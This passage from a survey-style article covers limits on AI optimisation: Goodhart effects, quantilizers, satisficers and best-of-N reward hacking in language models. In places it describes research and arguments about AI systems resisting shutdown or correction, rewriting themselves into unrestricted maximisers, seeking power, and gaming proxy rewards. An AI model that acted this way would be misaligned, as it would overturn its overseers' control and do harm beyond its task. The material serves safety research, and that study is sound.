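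One of their models describes an agent that picks at random among all options scoring at least t, which they note could represent a satisficer. To see what happens as t rises, suppose the true quality of a chatbot's possible answers follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Scorer A adds a normal error with the same standard deviation to every answer's true quality. Scorer B scores 99 answers in 100 correctly but gives the other one an undeserved bonus of at least 1, and the chance that this bonus exceeds y is 1/y².

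| Threshold | Average true quality of accepted answers, scorer A | Average true quality of accepted answers, scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Scorer B is right far more often than scorer A and gives better results at thresholds up to 3. But at a threshold of 10, nearly every answer that passes does so because of its bonus, and the accepted answers are hardly better than answers picked at random. A satisficer using scorer A loses quality by keeping its threshold low and gains nothing. With scorer B, the best threshold is between 2 and 3, and higher thresholds give worse results.

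Kwa and colleagues proved the general version. If the error is independent of true value and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then raising the threshold raises expected true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then expected true value falls back towards its average without selection as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Both results need slightly stronger conditions on the tails than the standard definitions of light-tailed and heavy-tailed.

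#### Penalties for straying from a trusted model

Developers of language models already use a softer limit on optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a model trained on text, train a reward model to predict how people would rate its answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Ortega and Braun used to penalise an agent's shift away from its starting probabilities.

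If scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence from the original model is arbitrarily small. Suppose the chance that the original model's answer scores above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000, and those answers score 2,000 on average. A new model that gives one of them 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average score by about 20 with a divergence of only 0.08. If it instead gives an answer that scores above a million once in every 100,000 replies, the average again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The new model behaves almost exactly like the original, so its answers are on average no more useful, even though its average score is much higher.

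Existing reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open-source reward models and mostly found light tails, although one model gave an ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text that a reward model overrated. The highest-scoring text they found was very improbable, so a language model that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence above 13, yet its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

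Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either, because they may depend on quality. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about answers with a true quality between −1 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of two, almost every answer that passes a high threshold is a middling one whose score was raised by noise. Its true quality is at most 1, however high the threshold. This example is adapted from Kwa and colleagues, and its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why OpenAI researchers observed overoptimisation in language models, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed.

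Capping the score would remove a heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to account for the size of huge gains or losses, just as the insurer's rule did not account for how much the flood contract could lose.

### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

A developer can also limit optimisation by ending training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which this provably helps.

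One can describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later moments. Every possible behaviour is then a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and behaviour earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Training on a proxy reward moves the agent in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, after which it must move along the face. Before it reaches a face, the agent also gains true reward if the directions of the true and proxy rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. Along the face, it can keep gaining proxy reward while losing true reward.

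Suppose a developer knows that the two directions differ by at most θ. If the agent's current path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises in proportion to cos φ. In the worst case, the path makes an angle φ + θ with the true direction, so true reward changes in proportion to cos(φ + θ). This is positive only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if

cos φ > sin θ

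The developer should therefore stop when the proxy's rate of gain, per unit of change in behaviour, falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. Training can continue until the rate drops to 17 per cent of the maximum if θ is 10 degrees, but must stop at 50 per cent if θ is 30 degrees. This rule resembles Stigler's for the car buyer, since both stop when the next step gains too little. Here, though, the developer stops because a slow gain may mean the agent is moving in the wrong direction.

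Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small artificial worlds, including grids up to 14 squares wide. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle would begin to fall, even if most would continue to rise. In the four-fifths of experiments where true reward did not fall, stopping early could only reduce it.

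The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate θ because they had constructed both rewards. A developer who sets θ too high loses more performance than necessary, while one who sets it too low may do as badly as with no early stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the process that produced the proxy, or by paying experts to judge some behaviour directly.

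#### The argument for a principled limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much less hopeful that developers of general-purpose AI can estimate the gap. They argue that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation is incomplete. They add that the objective can only approximate what developers want, because human preferences are vague and depend on context.

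The effect of strong optimisation depends on how the tail of the gap between proxy and goal compares with the tail of the goal. Maier and colleagues use recent mathematical work that distinguishes several outcomes. In the benign case, more optimisation remains useful. In the weak case, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero among the highest-scoring options, and further optimisation achieves nothing. In the strong case, the correlation becomes negative, so further optimisation does harm, and the expected value of the goal may fall without limit. Such a fall would be worse than catastrophic Goodhart as Kwa and colleagues define it, where value only returns to its starting level.

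Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot measure the tails or find the turning point in advance, because they cannot write down the true goal. They expect a capable, autonomous system pushed past this point to resist correction, because resisting helps it score well. They therefore want a limit on optimisation before anyone sees evidence of harm. Developers could apply this limit by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting a model's capacity.

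The argument supports caution more than any particular limit, because if nobody can locate the turning point, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit comes before it. The mathematical results also cover specific families of distributions, so Maier and colleagues' view that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI is a judgement about where real systems fall. Expert evaluations like those Karwowski and colleagues suggest could provide some evidence on this, at least for behaviour that experts can understand.

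### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

A limit on training doesn't determine how the finished agent makes choices. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even an agent that truly satisfices could be as dangerous as a maximiser if it can change its own program or create other agents.

Suppose the trading agent needs an expected profit of at least $1,000. It could work out a complicated series of trades, or it could rewrite itself as an agent that maximises expected profit and let that agent choose the trades. A maximiser never does worse than a satisficer by the measure it maximises, so it will reach $1,000 if any available series of trades does. Becoming a maximiser is therefore an acceptable plan, even though the new agent won't stop at $1,000. For a program that can easily edit itself, it may also be one of the simplest plans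 to find.

The argument makes an exception for cases where other agents would punish the satisficer for becoming a maximiser. It also assumes that the change costs little and works. Suppose a direct trade has an expected profit of $1,100, while building a maximiser has a 50% chance of earning $1,800 and otherwise earns nothing. Building the maximiser has an expected profit of only $900, so the agent must reject it. If success would earn a million dollars instead, the agent could easily accept the plan. The cost of building a maximiser is therefore least likely to deter the agent when the maximiser would be most powerful.

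A more basic objection is that a satisficer may not prefer a plan just because it is permitted. It has no preference between a $1,000 trade and a plan worth $1 million, so it has no reason to keep looking once it finds the trade. Its behaviour depends on the order of its search and how it chooses among acceptable plans.

Armstrong came to a similar view in 2015, writing that the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button to make one paperclip. The agent could still meet its target if it turned itself into a simple button-pressing program, became a maximiser of paperclips or of something else, or did enormous damage elsewhere before pressing the button. Armstrong also constructed an example of a satisficer that would choose not to become a maximiser, so the 2011 conclusion does not hold for every design.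 Anyone who wants a satisficer to have little effect on the world still has to build that preference in.

### Quantilizers and their bound

In a paper presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a specified rule for choosing among acceptable actions. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted source. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the source might take.

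The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution and scales up what remains so that the probabilities add to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each action has some cost, c(a), that the score leaves out and that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

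Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted base distribution. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can do at most ten times as much expected harm as its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. Quantilizing also gives the highest expected score possible within this limit, because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the best-scoring actions.

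Suppose a record of 100,000 typical decisions by human traders includes one that made a huge profit by crashing the market. A maximiser that ranks these decisions by profit picks the crash every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 1,000 most profitable decisions, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the crash.

The same limit applies to building a maximiser. If human traders almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer almost never does either, however profitable that would be. A plain satisficer lacks this protection because it accepts any plan that reaches the threshold.

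A quantilizer also limits how much more likely any single action can become. The KL penalty in RLHF does not, because the divergence is an average over everything the model does. In the earlier example, a language model raised the probability of some overrated answers from one in a million to 1 per cent, a 10,000-fold increase, with a divergence of only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence of about 4.6, yet it cannot make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

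#### Repeated decisions

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions. At 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 500 independent decisions is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The human traders' risk over the same 500 decisions would be about 0.5 per cent. To keep the quantilizer's risk below 1 per cent, its designers would need to set q at about 0.5, so that it picks at random from the better half of what people do.

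Quantilizing each decision separately protects less well against harms that require a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires two particular actions in succession, each with a base probability of 1 in 1,000. People cause the disaster once in a million pairs of decisions. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.01, each action may have a probability of 1 in 10, and the disaster a probability of 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the human rate. If the agent instead quantilizes over the pair as a single choice, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. For a long project, the agent would have to rank whole plans, and designers would need a trusted distribution over them.

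#### Hidden benefits

The derivation also assumes that the score leaves out only costs. Carey extended the analysis to cases where the score may also leave out benefits. Suppose half of a doctor's usual treatments have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the doctor's average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful treatments score slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from those, and its average hidden effect is −1,000.

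Carey expressed this as a guarantee. If the trusted source's average hidden effect is at least −k, and no action has a hidden benefit above c, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

(its expected visible score) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

For the doctor, k is zero, c is 1,000 and q is 0.5, so the hidden loss can be as much as 1,000. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only exact imitation of the trusted source has a guarantee, and the quantilizer has none. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantilizer between them. MIRI lists the related weakness that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Carey also tested quantilizers in simulated tasks.

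### Keeping options open

A trusted base distribution also affects whether an agent seeks power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that many kinds of agent, including satisficers and some quantilizers, tend to keep their options open. They argue that this happens because an agent that stays active or gains resources can reach more outcomes, so more of its possible goals favour doing so.

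They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0 and survives half the time in the other four, so on average it survives two times in three. A maximiser, which survives in four of the six orders, has the same average, as does an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random.

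The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one that contains n copies of it. Any goal can be turned into other versions by rearranging which outcomes have which values, and at least n times as many of these versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If staying active gives access to 100 times as many comparable outcomes as shutting down, then at least 100 times as many versions favour staying active. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its goal in this way can redirect its choices, and they expect more capable training methods to produce more retargetable agents.

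Their proof assumes that the satisficer picks uniformly at random from all the outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, that pass its threshold. It also assumes that the quantilizer starts with a uniform distribution over outcomes, instead of one based on human behaviour. Choosing a random outcome is very different from acting randomly at each moment, which Turner and Tadepalli illustrate by contrasting driving to a random destination with turning a steering wheel at random. An agent that can reach any destination it picks already has a lot of power.

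The result therefore doesn't contradict Taylor's bound. If people seize control of their organisation in one in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses their behaviour as its base does so in at most one in 1,000. If the base is instead uniform over outcomes, seizing control may already be common, and a limit of 1/q times its base probability rules out almost nothing.

The theorem also counts rearranged goals without accounting for how likely each one is. Developers don't assign goals by shuffling values among outcomes, and may be able to avoid many of the goals that favour gaining power. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build a dangerous agent. Even so, the theorem is a good reason to reject one version of the original hope, because a satisficer that can plan towards any outcome and picks at random from the acceptable ones has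 no built-in tendency to choose those with little impact.

### Aspiration-based designs

In 2024, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues published designs for agents that choose deliberately among acceptable plans. The user gives the agent an aspiration, such as a range within which the expected value of some quantity should fall. The agent does not aim to maximise this quantity. At each step, it works out which actions still allow it to meet the aspiration and chooses among them using explicit safety criteria. It then sets an aspiration for the next step so that the plan as a whole still meets the original one.

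Suppose the aspiration is an expected total between 9 and 11. After action A, the agent could achieve any expected total from 0 to 8. After action B, it could achieve anything from 5 to 1,000, and after action C, anything from 9 to 12. The agent rules out A. B and C are both acceptable, so a plain satisficer could choose either. If a safety criterion favours actions that leave the agent with less influence over the result, the agent chooses C. Other criteria can favour predictable results, or behaviour close to a known safe policy.

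The upper end of the range also weakens Armstrong's argument. An unrestricted maximiser would push the expected total far above 11, so building one is no longer acceptable. The agent might still build a maximiser for some other goal that happens to leave the total within the range, which is one reason it also needs the safety criteria.

When critics raised Turner's results, Heitzig replied that agents should select plans by explicit safety criteria instead of at random, and that he was not defending plain satisficers or quantilizers. Turner had claimed that any scheme based on expected utility would have the same tendency to seek power. Heitzig saw no formal proof of this, and thought the argument for it still relied on plans being chosen at random from some set.

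The published theorem partly supports each of them. Turner and Tadepalli proved the tendency for every decision rule, random or not, that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. But the proof does not cover an agent that also compares plans by how much influence they give it, because that comparison uses other information. Heitzig's design falls outside the theorem because of its safety criteria, and the aspiration alone would not be enough.

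Safety then depends mostly on those criteria. A measure of influence or disruption is a proxy, and an agent that picks the acceptable plan with the best safety score is optimising that proxy. It may find a plan that scores as harmless only because the measure missed some harm. The agent also calculates the expected total from its model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the true expected total may fall outside the range.

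Another objection is that a modest goal can still conflict with what people want. An agent that aims to make a fixed number of paperclips may expect people to shut it down, and may conclude that stopping them is the surest way to finish. An agent that instead aims for a set expected value has less reason to make success certain, since it can accept some chance of failure. This removes the conflict only if the safety criteria count interference with people as a serious fault.

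### The cost in performance

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a report on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI. The company considered limiting optimisation to avoid harm from flawed goals, but judged that this would reduce performance too much.

The mathematics of quantilizers supports this judgement for very difficult tasks. The limit Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. Suppose human researchers would solve a problem once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and their behaviour as its base solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. To have an even chance, it needs a q of 0.000002. But if those researchers would also cause a disaster once in 100,000 attempts, the limit on the probability of disaster at that q is 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. When success is much rarer than disaster in the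 base distribution, no value of q gives both a good chance of success and a useful guarantee.

By contrast, if people succeed at a routine task once in 50 attempts, and the score reliably ranks their successes highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 succeeds almost every time. Its chance of causing the same disaster is at most 1 in 2,000. Developers can extend this to harder tasks by using a more capable base, such as the behaviour of an existing AI model, but the guaranteed limit is then a multiple of that model's disaster rate, which they may know less well than the human rate.

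The performance lost by limiting optimisation also depends on the method. Karwowski and colleagues' method lost 10 to 44 per cent in simulations because it was designed to give a worst-case guarantee, and it lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward. Kwa and colleagues' results imply that with heavy-tailed errors a moderate threshold can give better true performance than a high one, so a developer who measures the loss by the proxy score will overstate it.

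DeepMind's judgement is therefore a stronger reason not to rely on limited optimisation for the most ambitious uses of AI than to reject it for routine decisions, where a small loss of performance may prevent serious harm. Developers have a commercial interest in performance, while much of the harm from a flawed goal may fall on people who never chose to use the system, so the two groups may disagree about how much performance to give up.

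## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Researchers have measured how much a good-enough rule reduces performance and how much harm it prevents, in simple learning agents and, more recently, in language models. Both effects depend on the agent, the proxy and the task.

### Slot machines with unknown payouts

Suppose that the best machine in a bandit problem pays 1.0 on average, the next best pays 0.9, and individual payouts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Under the logarithmic bound that Reverdy and colleagues quote, a maximiser must try the second-best machine roughly 2,800 times in the first million plays.

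An agent that accepts any average above 0.8 can skip this work, since both machines pass. But if it settles on the second machine, it loses 0.1 per play, or 100,000 over a million plays, while the maximiser loses only 280 through its 2,800 checks. Exploring less is therefore useful mainly when few plays remain or when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. Reverdy and colleagues mention robots that adapt after damage such as a failed motor. To speed up recovery, their designers had them look for any way of moving that exceeded a set performance level, instead of the best one.

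The saving also depends on a sensible aspiration level. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analysed a satisficing rule that fills gaps in the agent's experience with its aspiration level. If ρ is a machine's share of all plays so far, the agent estimates the machine's worth as

ρ × (average payout so far) + (1 − ρ) × (aspiration level)

and plays the machine with the highest estimate. Suppose that in 100 plays, machine A has had 80 and paid 0.5 on average, while machine B has had 20 and paid 0.4.

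| Aspiration level | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.80 | B |

With a level of 0.45, machine A passes and the agent stays with it. With a level of 0.9, neither machine passes, and B looks better only because the agent has tried it less. As the agent plays B more, B's estimate falls and the agent returns to A, whose estimate has meanwhile drifted back up. If the two machines' averages don't change, the agent keeps giving B about 44 per cent of its plays indefinitely.

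Shinriki and colleagues simulated this with eight machines, each giving a reward of 1 with a fixed random probability and otherwise nothing, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They first set the aspiration level halfway between the true averages of the two best machines. The rule's total shortfall against always playing the best machine was then smaller than that of an earlier satisficing method, SAT-UCB+. When they set the level at 1.0, which no machine could reach, the agent never settled and its shortfall grew at a constant rate.

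A version that lowers its own aspiration level in response to evidence did better than SAT-UCB+, even when it started at 1.0. This is the falling aspiration level Simon described, and it behaved much better than the swinging levels in Wall's simulated organisation. One likely reason is that the level could never fall below the best average payout the agent had seen, so it couldn't drop far enough for the agent to accept a poor machine.

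The first result is less impressive than it looks because only the best machine passes the halfway level. The agent is still maximising, with a hint that nobody could give without already knowing the payouts. The simulations are better evidence for the harm of setting the level too high than for the benefits of a modest level.

### Quantilizers against specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on a proxy without doing the intended task. Carey adapted three simulated games so that each had a proxy that an agent could game, and trained a maximiser on each proxy.

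| Game | What the designer wanted | Proxy | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Stay upright and move forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

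The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 attempts), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). Carey ranked the attempts by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate only those. Another network imitated all the attempts.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the designer's true measure in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, which copied people and ignored the proxy, but quantilizers with larger fractions did not improve on the imitator substantially. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

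In theory, Video Pinball was the most promising game because it was the only one whose proxy score left out nothing but a penalty. The quantilizer's guarantee covers that case, but it applies to an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one from a sample of human play. The top 1 per cent of attempts amounts to about 38 games of Hopper and only 4 of Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, choosing a smaller fraction didn't consistently raise the proxy score, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the games Carey had selected. With five training runs per setting, the experiment can't distinguish this problem from a weakness in quantilizing itself.

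### Best-of-N and the fall in quality

Best-of-N applies strong selection to a language model's answers without retraining the model. The developer generates N answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and gives the user the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than N times as likely as before, which is the same limit that applies to a quantilizer with q = 1/N. That limit gives little protection if bad answers with high scores are fairly common.

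Suppose each answer's score is its percentile among all the answers the model might give. For most answers, the score equals the true quality, but a few at the very top are worthless and were scored highly by mistake.

| N | Average score of the chosen answer | True quality if the top 1% are worthless | True quality if the top 5% are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
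| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

As N grows, the score keeps rising, while true quality rises and then falls. The best N is 4 if the scorer is wrong about the top 5 per cent, and 9 or 10 if it is wrong about the top 1 per cent. If the scorer is always right, true quality equals the average score and a larger N always helps. The average scores are the same in all three cases, so a developer needs a separate measure of quality to tell whether true quality peaks, and at what N.

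#### The formal condition

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the shape of this curve. They call the fall reward hacking, and the setting at which it begins the hacking threshold. If r(u) is the true quality of an answer at percentile u, best-of-N gives an average quality of

∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du, taken over u from 0 to 1

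As N grows, the factor N u^(N−1) steadily shifts weight towards the highest-scoring answers. By the paper's theorem, average quality under any method that shifts weight in this way has at most one turning point, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although the paper describes reward hacking as inevitable, the theorem allows for a scorer good enough that quality never falls.

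Khalaf and colleagues state the result too broadly, for any true quality that is bounded and never negative. Suppose true quality is 1 for answers in the lower half of the scores, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. Average quality then falls from 0.51 at N = 1 to 0.08 at N = 5, rises to 0.94 at N = 500 and falls to almost zero at N = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in the table. A developer who relies on the theorem is therefore assuming that the scorer's errors follow a fairly simple pattern.

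#### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

When there is a single peak, it lies where a further increase in N stops helping:

∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

HedgeTune, the remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose, solves this equation from data. The developer collects a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and computes the best N. The method can also tune a softer rule, in which the program picks one of the N answers at random but favours higher scores to a degree set by λ. At λ = 0 all N answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N.

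Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, building in the flaw themselves. The true score equalled the proxy score up to a cut-off, then fell as the proxy score rose further. Under best-of-N, the true score rose and then fell as N increased. When the flaw affected only the top 5 per cent of answers, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ achieved a true score about 10 per cent higher than best-of-N from around N = 50.

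In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human preferences. They trained much smaller reward models on its rankings of pairs of answers, and in some runs they added errors to a quarter of the rankings. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs that showed the rise and fall, the tuned settings reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where favouring answers with high proxy scores made results worse throughout, it was best to ignore the proxy and use the original model's answers.

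HedgeTune's main limitation, as Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs true scores. They suggest getting these from a language model acting as judge, or from a better reward model that is too expensive to run routinely. Either can make mistakes. If the judge overrates the same answers as the proxy, HedgeTune will find no decline in the true score and will recommend too high an N. The experiments avoided this problem because they treated the large reward model's scores as the true scores.

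### Helpfulness with a floor under harmlessness

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method called SITAlign that scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, whereas best-of-N combines everything people want into a single score. As the language model writes, SITAlign steers each choice of word towards a more helpful answer while keeping the expected harmlessness score above a threshold. The paper calls this satisficing and credits Simon, but it is optimisation under a constraint.

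To choose the threshold, the researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0, and sorted them into six bands. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to classify the answers as harmless or harmful. It classified about 90 per cent of those scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12, which still admits the roughly 10 per cent classified as harmful.

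GPT-4 also graded each method's answers against those of a reference model. On safety-related prompts, SITAlign matched or beat the reference model on helpfulness more often than another method, MOD, did, by a margin of 22.3 per cent. MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, did better than SITAlign on harmlessness. SITAlign's target was to match or beat the reference model on harmlessness in half the comparisons, so GPT-4 could find its answer more harmful in the other half. The experiment shows that using a floor can increase helpfulness while reducing harmlessness. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the extra harmful answers are, which a count of wins and ties doesn't measure.

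The researchers also varied the threshold. Raising it made the answers less helpful, while harmlessness ratings rose at first and then levelled off. They concluded that harmlessness does not need to be maximised once it reaches a threshold. The ratings may instead have levelled off because the score stops tracking harmlessness at high values. The paper leaves open whether its thresholds help against overoptimisation.

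#### Tuning the limit on sample prompts

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from a limit on average harm and calculate how heavily to penalise harm in order to meet it. Their method, LARA, gives each answer the score

helpfulness − λ × cost

where cost is a harmfulness score from a separate model, and then applies best-of-N. A larger λ lowers the average cost and usually makes the answers less helpful. LARA therefore searches for the smallest λ that meets the limit on a calibration set, for which Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each.

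They tried a range of limits on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, with N = 20. Lower costs mean less harmful answers.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | |

A limit of −3 has no effect, because the model meets it without any penalty. Near −4.5, tightening the limit slightly makes λ ten times larger, and beyond that no set of the model's answers would comply. Within a narrow range, a limit can therefore have no effect, be useful or be impossible to meet, and a developer has to run the calibration to find out which.

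For their main tests, Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and at 0.8 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B. They explained that Llama could be held to a stricter limit because its average cost was already low, while Qwen needed a more permissive one. This is reasonable for testing a method, but it fits the limit to what each model can achieve, much as Simon's chooser adjusts an aspiration level. Users can't infer from it how much harm either model will do.

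LARA with best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, based on 1,024 test prompts scored by two outside reward models. A method that retrains the model did better. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers, changing λ made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues found that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models, and concluded that it was rating overall quality instead of the two properties separately. They recommend using the reward models to judge the trade-off.

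That explanation is plausible, but it favours the measure on which LARA does well, and only human ratings could show whether it is correct. It also raises a doubt about SITAlign, because if GPT-4 merges the two qualities in the same way, its harmlessness judgements may partly reflect how helpful an answer seemed.

LARA limits only the average cost. With a limit of −4, a model can give 99 answers with a cost of −4.2 and one with a cost of 15.8, and still meet the limit exactly. Chittepu and colleagues point out that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures. They also warn that the calibrated λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. As a precaution, a developer could recalibrate on many random resamples of the prompts and use one of the higher values of λ, but the researchers did not analyse how much protection this gives.

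### Stopping when an answer is good enough

Best-of-N also wastes computing time when a good answer comes early, as generating a fixed batch of routes did. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, replaced the fixed number of tries with the route planner's rule, which compares the expected gain from another try with the computing time it would take.

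Unlike the route planner, which had the distribution of its scores available, a developer sampling from a language model doesn't know how the answers' scores are distributed. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm generates a minimum number of answers and fits a curve to the upper half of their scores. From that curve it estimates what further sampling could bring, and the estimate is deliberately optimistic to avoid stopping too early after a few unlucky answers. The algorithm stops when the best score so far passes a threshold calculated from the estimate.

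A single threshold for all prompts would not work, because reward models' scores fall in very different ranges for different prompts. Suppose answers to one question score between −2 and 2, while answers to another score between 5 and 9. With a threshold of 4, the program would never stop on the first question and would accept any answer to the second. Kalayci and colleagues found large differences in typical scores across 100 prompts, even with the same language model and reward model.

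They therefore measure each answer against a benchmark for its own prompt, the estimated 99th percentile of the scores. If an answer scores v and the benchmark is κ, its acceptance rate is

2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ), up to a maximum of 1

This is meant to approximate the chance that a user would accept the answer. The rate is 54 per cent for an answer one point below the benchmark and 24 per cent for an answer two points below. A developer can either set a penalty for each generation or set a target rate, such as 90 per cent, and have the program stop when it reaches that rate.

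Kalayci and colleagues tested 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, making 1,600 combinations. For each, they generated 960 answers and replayed them in 100 random orders. At target rates of 75 per cent and above, the stopping rule needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer generations than a fixed N that reached the same rate, and the saving grew as the target rose. When both methods used the same amount of computation, the stopping rule found the higher-scoring answer more than 54 per cent of the time at most of the costs they tried.

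These savings are in computing time for a given proxy score, and the experiments did not measure true quality. If the top-scoring 5 per cent of answers had been worthless, as in the earlier example, a program that waited for an answer above a threshold as high as the 99th percentile would have saved time but delivered only worthless answers.

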